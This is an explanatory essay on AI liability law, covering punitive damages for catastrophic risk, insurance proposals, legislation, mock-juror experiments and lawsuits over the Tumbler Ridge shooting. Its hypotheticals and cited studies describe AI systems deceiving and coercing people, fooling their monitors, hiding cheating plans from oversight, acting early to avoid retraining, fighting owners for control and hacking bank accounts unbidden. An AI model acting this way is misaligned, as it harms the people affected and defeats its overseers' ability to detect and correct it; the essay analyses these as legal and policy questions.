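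Weil therefore adds compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. A regulator could estimate the worst harm the model might do. The developer would then have to find an insurer to cover that harm, or persuade investors to put up the money. The requirement is aimed at developers who underestimate the danger of their own models, since the insurer would make its own estimate and charge accordingly.

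Insurance coverage is limited, however, and Weil told Filan that the ceiling was about $10 billion. He would let each developer show how much coverage it could get. The punitive damages it paid in smaller cases would then reflect the risk of harm above that amount.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools a second AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Dividing that among the participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

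The catastrophe never happened, but Weil argues that the people who released the system probably could not have been confident it would fail in such a limited way. They presumably thought it was aligned, and they were wrong. A system that can fool its monitor might have hidden its misalignment until it could do much more harm.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which Weil wrote for engineers, gives the general formula. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

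S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where N is the expected uninsurable harm ($2 billion in the example), CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the system. Each participant suffered a hundredth of the total. EP is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injuries would halve the risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries the system causes. The participants all suffered the same kind of injury, so for them the last fraction is 1.

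The elasticities determine which victims receive punitive damages. If the same system also gave cooking advice that made people ill, those victims would receive compensation but almost no punitive damages, because correcting the recipes would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The $2 billion in the example is the right amount only if the developer was certain to face a suit like this one. If the flaw had just a one in ten chance of showing up in a small case, the developer expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost the public $2 billion. The formula can correct for this, because CT is an expected amount. A one in ten chance of $10 million in injuries makes CT $1 million, so each participant's share rises to a tenth of N, and the total to $20 billion. But the same post suggests having juries simply add up the harm the system has actually done, which would bring back the shortfall.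 Even with the correction, a developer with $100 billion could pay the full amount only if the chance of a small case was at least 2 percent.

The sums also grow quickly with the size of the catastrophe. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that ran a one in a million risk of human extinction would pay a millionth of what extinction would cost. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. A one in 100,000 risk would cost $800 billion, which the same developer could not pay. Punitive damages of this kind can therefore deter only catastrophes improbable enough that a developer could pay their expected cost.

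Almost no state awards damages for the value of a person's life to the person who died. If courts applied this rule literally, a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages. Weil told Filan that he doubts any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Malice and the 200-to-1 ratio

Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in an AI case. He argues that punitive damages make economic sense whenever compensation alone deters too little, even if the defendant was neither malicious nor reckless. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to adopt his either.

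That leaves legislatures, which could drop the requirement for AI alone and so avoid Trout's objection that the change would affect all of tort law. But when legislators change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue, as Weil also concedes.

Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so a developer that skipped an obvious test would not benefit from its ignorance. In this respect, his rule would be better than the present one, which can punish a developer for what its own tests reveal.

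The Constitution is a harder problem, because the Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it threw out an award 500 times as large as the buyer's $4,000 loss on a repainted car. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. If a court cut it to 9 to 1, each participant would get $900,000 in punitive damages, and the developer would pay a total of $90 million for a $2 billion risk.

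Weil points out that some precedents support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. Probably the most useful is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost far more if it had worked. That is close to Weil's own reasoning about near misses. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. This rule seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would not be parties to a suit by 100 trial participants.

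Weil responds that a statute would give companies fair notice of what they might have to pay, which is one of the Supreme Court's main concerns. But notice does not solve the problem of punishing a company for risks to people who are not part of the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to make the company pay most of the money to the state as a civil penalty. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would still apply, but a court would compare the penalty with the gravity of the company's conduct rather than with one plaintiff's loss. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all of the punitive damages.

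Weil's proposal would also require changes to insurance law. California and New York, among other states, bar insurers from covering punitive damages, because a company that can pass the damages on to its insurer isn't really punished. If insurers can't cover the punitive damages in Weil's system, they have little reason to care about the risk of catastrophe, and the cautious outside scrutiny he wants from them would cover only smaller harms.

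### Guessing the odds

A jury has no obvious way to find out that the risk was 0.2 percent. The punitive damages would be $200 million if it settled on 0.02 percent and $20 billion if it settled on 2 percent, and AI experts' estimates of risk differ by at least that much.

Weil replies that nobody can avoid such guesses. A regulator deciding how strict to be also has to make one, and has to do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen the system fail. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he describes how expert witnesses might make the estimate. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate whether the system could follow that route, and another would estimate how likely it was to do so if it could. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since there may be routes nobody has thought of.

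The same post tells evaluators to use the incident when choosing which routes to examine, but not to raise their estimates because of it, since the developer didn't know about the incident when releasing the system. This reduces the jury's advantage over the regulator. The incident can still show what a reasonable developer would have discovered.

Weil also told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. This holds only for awards the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, but half of juries would award nothing and the other half would award $160 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion expects to lose only $50 billion.

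Trout thinks developers would learn very little about what to fix from a penalty this indirect, and that they might find spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety. A legal team that persuaded a jury that the risk in the clinical trial was 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent would save its client $1.8 billion.

### Fixing only the small incidents

A developer might also learn to prevent the lawsuits without making catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its system never to lie to patients without fixing whatever made the system willing to deceive people.

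Weil's formula prevents part of this problem. If the developer cuts the number of injured participants from 100 to 50 but leaves N unchanged, each receives $40 million and the total is still $2 billion. But if the developer prevents every small injury, nobody can sue, and it saves the whole $2 billion even though the risk of catastrophe is the same. The developer therefore gains most by eliminating all the small injuries that would have served as warnings, which is also the worst result for the public.

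Weil acknowledged this danger to Filan. His best defense is the elasticity term, which concentrates punitive damages on injuries that developers would naturally prevent in ways that also reduce the larger risk. This works if the cheapest way to stop a system from deceiving patients is to make it honest. If a narrow patch is cheaper, a developer that cares only about its own costs will choose the patch. A 2025 OpenAI study gives some reason to worry about patches. When researchers penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and often went on cheating.

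Large awards could also lead developers to take more risks. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer facing ruin has less to lose from a second disaster. While the first case is still in court, it may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing ahead with a risky project that could earn enough to save it. His objection is to liability in general, but a system that adds $2 billion to a $10 million claim would put companies in that position more often.

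### Which catastrophes give a warning

These proposals assume that small-scale harms will come before large ones. Weil replies that nobody has to be hurt for his system to work, because developers will take care as long as they think small-scale harms are likely. He agrees that the system fails if developers don't expect such harms. He has no strong reason to think they will be rare, but he calls this a real uncertainty.

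An alarming incident is enough only if someone suffers a legally recognized injury and traces it to the model, and if the precaution that would have prevented the injury also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Misuse already produces many small injuries, mostly through fraud and hacking. Getting better at catching fraudsters would do little to help a developer stop a terrorist from making a virus, so fraud cases are poor warnings of a pandemic. Failed terrorist attacks would be better warnings, but they often injure nobody who could sue. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and apparently made nobody seriously ill, because it had used a harmless strain. Its nerve gas attack in the city of Matsumoto the next year killed eight people, nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway. If a chatbot had helped with the Matsumoto attack, the attack would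 have been a warning shot in Weil's sense. But the first successful attack with a contagious virus could be the catastrophe itself. Weil's system is more promising for hacking, because a worm may well shut down one company before another worm shuts down a power grid.

The break-ins of July 2026 show that misaligned behavior can also be discovered before a catastrophe. But victims whose only loss is the cost of investigating an intrusion may have no tort claim, and Weil's formula gives no punitive damages without compensable harm, however frightening the incident was.

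A flaw in a misaligned model is present in every copy, so it has many chances to show up, and repairing it may well reduce the larger risk. Weil described to Filan several kinds of system that might reveal their misalignment early. One might be too weak to succeed. Another might care only about finishing its clinical trial, so that getting caught afterward wouldn't matter to it. A third might act too soon because it expects retraining to change its goals. A capable system that has no reason to hurry is the exception, and people worry about that kind most.

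Misalignment currently seems more likely than misuse to produce a usable warning, except in hacking, where both produce one. That could change as models get better at recognizing when people are watching them.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson suggested something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes control before its owners notice anything wrong. Hanson worries about this less than many people do. But he reasons that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, in which the system tries to hide its plans and fails, for instance. He would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and set damages at

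D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N here is a count of how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
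- it stole property from others

The system in the clinical trial acted as an agent, deceived people and arguably escaped careless monitoring, so three of the eight conditions apply. If M is $10 million and F is 4, the damages are $20 million × 64, or about $1.3 billion. If all eight conditions applied, the damages would be about $1.3 trillion.

Awards under this formula are easier to predict than under Weil's, because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Because M is always above zero, the formula also imposes a penalty when the harm is tiny, so it would suit a break-in that did little damage. When Filan asked him about the formula, Weil objected that it gives equal weight to eight very different conditions and that several of them are matters of degree. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a system that helps to write its own successor's code is "self-improving".

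The formula also does very little about misuse. If a terrorist used an obedient chatbot to make a weapon, perhaps two of the conditions would apply, and the multiplier would be 16 instead of 65,536. Hanson designed the formula for systems that turn against their owners, where it might do some good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see it helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

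In a response on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer at first saw the proposal as nearly a total ban but came to prefer it to a pause in AI development. The writer suggested that the most ambitious labs carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If the usual limit on coverage is about $10 billion, labs can now buy only the bottom of that range.

### The state as insurer

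Trout proposes requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to buy catastrophe coverage from the government. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee wouldn't depend on a lawsuit or on an earlier incident that warned of the danger. It would cover both misuse and misalignment, as long as the government asked about both when setting the price.

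To set the price, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves, on how likely various disasters are. Developers have a reason to give low estimates, since these would reduce their fees. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

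The fees would help pay for safety research, which developers neglect because their rivals benefit from it too. Trout proposes "quadratic financing", in which the government tops up private contributions and favors projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The government would add nothing to a single $5 million contribution, but if five developers gave $1 million each, it would add $20 million, for a total of $25 million.

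This addresses the problem of shared research better than anything in Weil's system, but it does less to encourage each developer to take care. If the fee depends mainly on computing power, a developer that spends $300 million on safeguards pays the same as a reckless rival with an equally large model. Trout wants fees to fall as developers reduce their risks, but the experts would have to learn what each company had done and adjust their estimates. The survey could also be wrong, and nobody has used it to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

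### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that these proposals should be the main way of controlling AI. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation, because a regulator can demand precautions against harms that no company could pay for. They also worry that under liability alone, the companies that most underestimate the danger will be the most eager to release models, whereas regulation would bind those companies whatever they believed.

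They would still keep tort law alongside regulation. Courts can respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and it is harder for an industry to capture fifty state court systems than one agency. The threat of damages also gives a company a reason to do more than the rules require. They are therefore wary even of laws that would protect a company from suits if it followed approved standards. Such a law might keep safety practices from improving while the science is still at an early stage.

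Weil argues that regulators can't write adequate rules because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. Companies know more than regulators do, and liability makes them use what they know. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it is less persuasive against requirements to test models, report incidents or admit outside inspectors, which don't assume that the regulator knows how to make the systems safe.

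In September 2024, after his article with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging and that regulation is urgent.

Ramakrishnan also offers legislators less ambitious changes to liability than Weil's. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable if they had not used such evaluators, or had not taken a precaution that a comparable company was using. Executives could not pay for a catastrophe either, but the threat of losing their own money might influence people who would otherwise lose only their shareholders' money. These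 changes would not require a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough.

### What legislators have done

No American legislature has enacted anything like Weil's system. The frontier AI laws passed so far are regulatory and enforced by the state. Bills that would change what victims can recover have made less progress.

| Text | Status | Harm by users | Harm by the model itself | New right for victims to sue |
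|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted | If the product is defective | If the product is defective | Yes |
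| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | If the product is defective | If the product is defective | Yes |

California's SB 1047 came closest to writing a tort standard into a statute. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care not to cause or materially enable "critical harms", which included mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Only the state's attorney general could have sued for damages or penalties under it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

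A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves out the general duty of care. As Ramakrishnan notes, the safety plans required by SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act must cover both human misuse and serious crimes by a model acting alone. California's plans must also cover a model that evades its developer's control. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the $300 million precaution that a developer with $100 billion would refuse to take. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The disclosures that both laws require will therefore probably matter more than the fines.

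The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules. Liability would depend on whether the system was defective, so the bill could cover a model that was too easy to misuse as well as one that misbehaved. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would help with Weil's concern about developers abroad, although a victim would still have to find assets to collect. The bill does not address insurance or uninsurable risks. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

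A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, was closer to Weil's thinking and covered only misalignment. It would have made developers strictly liable to bystanders when a model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor foresaw it. The bill did not pass that year.

Other bills would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI tools, if the developers disclose how their models work. It has little to do with crime or with models that act on their own. Illinois's SB 3444, which legislators considered in spring 2026, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion in property damage, whether a criminal or the model itself was responsible. The shield would apply as long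 as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Since a developer can't pay for the very largest harms anyway, the shield would weaken deterrence most for disasters costing a few billion dollars, where liability could otherwise work well.

Congress has also considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state liability rules, and Weil (2025) opposed it in *The case for AI liability*. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

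The European Union has gone further than the United States on ordinary injuries. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. A criminal's involvement does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim, so the directive can cover misuse as well as misalignment. But it compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work, so a company could not use it to recover losses from a model wiping its servers. The directive doesn't provide punitive damages when a developer risks a catastrophe, and it doesn't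 require developers to insure against one.

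## Experiments on how jurors assign blame and damages

In an American tort trial, a jury usually decides who was at fault, how to divide the fault and how much the defendants should pay. Few lawsuits over harm by AI have reached a jury, so the best evidence on what jurors would do comes from experiments in which volunteers read about an invented case and answer as if they were on the jury.

### Who gets the AI's share of the blame

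Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a real AI trial, and published it in November 2026 as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They recruited 199 Americans and gave each of them two of four stories:

- a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice
- a man with kidney problems who followed a diet plan that a friend had got from an AI system
- an editor who gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it
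- an AI agent that deleted a business's files

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

At first, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They blamed the AI much more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted files (nearly 40 percent of responses) than for the kidnapping (16 percent) or the diet (10 percent), where the researchers had given the company no causal role in the harm.

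Three participants started with the same division for the manuscript: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was no longer included, they reassigned its 15 points differently.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Kept the other three in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifted blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

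If the loss was $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share, the company owes $55,000 in the first row, and the victim can recover at most $90,000. In the third row, the company owes $30,000, and the victim can recover at most $75,000, or only $30,000 if the user has no money.

Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) raised the share of the victim, the user or both by more than a small margin. However, removing one party and keeping the rest in proportion raises every remaining share. The victim or user was assigned more than this proportional division would give in 26 of 95 responses (27 percent), which seems the fairer figure. Both figures are percentages of responses, not of the AI's fault that went to somebody other than the company.

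California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the model, puts jurors in roughly the same position as these participants in the second round. But it doesn't require jurors to add the model's share of the fault to the company's, and some probably won't. Mock jurors also blamed victims heavily. In the diet story, they assigned an average of 64 percent of the fault to the man who got ill.

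In a third round, the researchers tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get a victim paid. A third of participants learned ordinary rules, under which a victim's own fault reduces her award and each defendant pays its own share. The rest learned a rule whose outcome changes sharply at a set percentage of fault. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault gets nothing. Under another, a company that is at least 51 percent at fault can be made to pay the other defendant's share too. An on-screen calculator showed who would owe what.

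Only 10 of 258 responses crossed a cliff among participants who had been told about one, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. The cliffs made findings on the victim's side of the line an estimated 3.9 percentage points more common, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6. One participant raised a company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent because they assumed, with no basis in the story, that the company had said the manuscript would be safe.

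Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly liable for AI harm without tempting jurors to invent fault. Joint liability would not help a victim, though, if jurors had shifted the AI's share of the fault to her. The evidence that jurors won't invent fault is fairly weak, because participants had already answered the same question twice before they heard the rule and may have stuck to their answers. Real verdicts suggest that jurors do adjust fault to its legal consequences. The paper cites an analysis by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where doing so would leave her with nothing.

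### A criminal user compared with a self-directed model

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied whether the user or the model chose to do wrong, which none of those earlier stories did. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into hundreds of bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

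When a malicious user had ordered the hack, participants gave him an average rating of 87 and the AI 47. When he had only asked the AI to make money quickly and it chose to hack on its own, he got 50 and the AI 74. In another version, the user mentioned his political ambitions and the AI decided on its own to seek money and influence. The ratings were nearly the same (49 and 73), although employer liability law might distinguish this case from the previous one.

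A further experiment, with 159 people, added the developer.

| | Blame, user ordered the hack | Blame, AI chose to hack | Foresight, user ordered the hack | Foresight, AI chose to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 | 71 | 25 |
| AI system | 49 | 68 | 53 | 61 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 | 81 | 62 |

"Foresight" is how far participants thought each party could have foreseen the outcome. They blamed the developer about equally whether a criminal user ordered the hack or the AI chose it. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of fault. But if a jury divided fault between the user and the developer in proportion to these ratings, the developer would bear about 47 percent when the user ordered the hack and 69 percent when the AI chose it. Both are far more than the 10 percent in the earlier example of a $5 billion attack.

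The comparison has a serious flaw, because the two developers differed in what they knew. In the misuse story, the developer had tested the system, found that it could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment story, the developer had failed to test it properly. The difference in foresight (81 against 62) may therefore have nothing to do with misuse or misalignment. No version included a careful developer either, though careful developers most need to know whether a jury would find them liable.

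Participants also seem to hold people to a higher standard than machines. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money and he decided to rob the bank's customers, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. Experiments on self-driving cars have often found the opposite. For example, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an autonomous vehicle than for one caused by a human driver.

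Whom people would make pay matters more for deterrence than how they feel about the machine. Nguyen and colleagues review research with mixed findings on this. In one experiment, people who read about a moral violation by an AI system judged the system more harshly, but not the organization or programmers behind it. In another, participants held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

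A developer whose model runs inside another company's agent may benefit somewhat if its lawyers describe the model and the tool it directs as separate parts. Carro and Lagnado did this with the AI that chose to hack, dividing it into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. Participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79 and the model 70, and the user's rating fell from 50 to 28. However, they were rating software and might have judged two companies differently.

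### From outrage to dollars

Participants in these AI experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, for a few dollars, knowing that nobody would have to pay damages. Real jurors listen to witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to agree on a verdict. Older research on punitive damages is a little more realistic, because mock jurors deliberated in some of the studies. It is also relevant to Weil's proposal that juries award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that never happened.

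*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) found that people largely agree about how outrageous a company's conduct was, and how severely to punish it, when they answer on a scale of 0 to 6, but disagree widely when they answer in dollars. Sunstein and his colleagues think this is because the dollar scale has no upper limit and no reference points.

Dollar awards vary widely even after jurors deliberate. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman put 3,048 Arizonans on 509 six-person mock juries and gave each jury half an hour to agree on a punishment in one of 15 injury cases. Differences between the cases explained almost half of the variation in the juries' punishment ratings but only 6 percent of the variation in their dollar awards. Among juries that agreed on a rating of "substantial" punishment, the middle 80 percent of awards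 ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

Deliberation also changed the typical award. In the most serious case, about a seaman injured by molten sulfur, the median was $1.5 million before jurors deliberated and $10 million afterward. An average that depends this much on half an hour of discussion is hard to trust, which is a problem for Weil, who is content with juries that are right on average. Nobody can say which median was closer to the right award.

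Punitive awards seem more predictable in real trials. The same paper cites work by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues, who found that the compensatory award predicts the punitive award fairly well. The mock juries could not use compensation to distinguish between cases, because it was $200,000 in every case. But the finding does little to support Weil's system. Real juries may keep their punitive awards consistent by looking at the compensation, and his system would have them award 200 times that amount.

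### Jurors and the arithmetic of deterrence

A multiplier for victims who never collect works only if jurors are willing to apply it. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) tested whether they are by telling 699 people how often companies in a case like this one pay their victims. Compensation was again $200,000, so if one victim in ten collects, the correct punitive award is another $1.8 million.

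| Chance that the company has to pay | Typical punitive award | Award needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.89 million | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $0.97 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1.01 million | $0.8 million |

The awards barely changed, and if anything moved in the wrong direction. The researchers also asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago, who study the economics of deterrence in their first year, about a case involving an extremely reckless employer. The judge had struck out punitive damages because the victim was certain to be compensated anyway, and 84 percent of the students disagreed with that decision. People seem to punish in proportion to their outrage. This could be a problem for Weil's system, since jurors may see little reason to punish a company that was reasonably careful.

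Jurors in that experiment had no formula. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 people a formula, and few of them calculated the right figure. Many dropped the formula when they heard what the plaintiff's lawyer wanted or what the media had reported about similar awards. Weil's formula has more terms than a simple multiplier, so it would presumably be even harder for jurors to apply.

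### Small probabilities in hindsight

Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998) tested how knowing about an accident changes people's view of the risk. Participants read about a railroad whose track the federal safety board wanted repaired before any more trains ran. Some had to decide, before any accident, whether the order to stop the trains should stand. Others learned that the trains had legally kept running and that one had crashed and polluted a river, and they had to decide whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Among mock jurors, 33 percent of those deciding before an accident ruled against the railroad, compared with 67 percent of those deciding afterward. Among 95 state judges, the figures were 15 and 25 percent.

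Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups answered different questions and an accident is some evidence that the risk was high. But the article describes a similar experiment, by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, with more closely matched questions. Twenty-four percent of students would have hired a bridge operator to guard against a winter accident, but once the accident had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent for not having hired one.

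The size of the loss made almost no difference to the railroad jurors. Of those told that the accident had done $24 million of damage, 68 percent would have imposed punitive damages, compared with 66 percent of those told that it had done $240,000. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. That is more than nine times the damage in the smaller accident, so under the Hand formula, leaving the track alone would have been reasonable even if that accident had been certain. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that mock jurors made their largest errors about negligence in cases with a low probability and a large loss. AI catastrophes broadly fit that description.

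It is less clear which way jurors would err. Hastie and Viscusi cite research showing that people overestimate small risks once somebody points them out, and overreact to new technologies and to risks nobody can measure. This suggests that a jury would exaggerate a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. But *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (Greene, 2021) reports that the severity of the actual injury influences whether mock jurors find a defendant liable at all. If an AI system injured 100 people and was then shut down, jurors might take the modest harm as proof that the danger was modest. The railroad and bridge experiments can't settle this because the disaster happened in their scenarios.

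Judges did better than jurors in several of these experiments, so a legislature that wanted damages for uninsurable risk might have a judge or an agency set the amount. Schkade and colleagues favor something similar for punitive damages generally, perhaps with the jury rating the conduct on a fixed scale. But hindsight also affected judges, nearly doubling their estimates of the chance of a railroad accident.

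Exxon paid for part of this research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers say the conclusions are their own. The funding is a reason to want replications that no oil company paid for, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

### Punishing a company for doing the sums

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 mock jurors cases in which some companies had systematically weighed the cost of a safety measure against the risk. The jurors awarded punitive damages more often against those companies than against companies that had not done the analysis. Yet under the Hand formula, companies are supposed to make this same comparison, so the finding gives AI developers one more reason not to record what they know about a risk.

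However, participants who read about the hacked bank accounts blamed a developer that had skipped proper testing as much as one that had tested and gone ahead, so ignorance might not protect a developer either. The experiments studied jurors, judges and students, not companies, so nobody knows which of these fears would influence a real developer more, or whether either would change its safety spending. A company's lawyers would also consider the chance of a settlement and whether a judge would reduce the award.

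## Lawsuits over crimes committed by users

No jury has yet decided whether an AI company must pay for a violent crime by one of its users. But dozens of people, most of them since April 2026, have sued OpenAI over such crimes. Their suits give a rough idea of what a developer could lose from misuse. OpenAI has changed some of its safeguards in the meantime, though the suits may not be the reason.

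### Tumbler Ridge

Both sides agree on the main events. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been discussing gun violence. After a human review, the company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

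About two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not called the police because it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it then required. She added that it had since loosened its criteria and would report the same account today. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

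The two sides disagree about who decided not to tell the police. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended telling the police and that Altman and other executives overruled them, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested their account. The dispute matters because a reviewer who misjudges a hard case is at worst careless, while an executive who overrules a specific warning may have consciously disregarded a danger, which can justify punitive damages.

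The law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed the first seven suits in federal court in San Francisco on April 29, with claims that include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting. One plaintiff is Maya Gebala, a twelve-year-old who survived being shot in the head and neck. *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, describes her complaint in detail. She alleges that ChatGPT deepened the shooter's fixation because OpenAI chose to let it discuss violence at all. She also argues that ChatGPT was practicing therapy without a license, and that OpenAI therefore had a psychotherapist's duty to warn under *Tarasoff*.

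The therapy argument looks weak, but a simpler allegation may hurt OpenAI more. Gebala alleges that a help page on OpenAI's website told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with a different email address. If so, the ban on a user whom the company considered dangerous was little more than an inconvenience, and a stricter ban would have placed little burden on the company. OpenAI can reply that a determined teenager would have thought of using a second email address without help.

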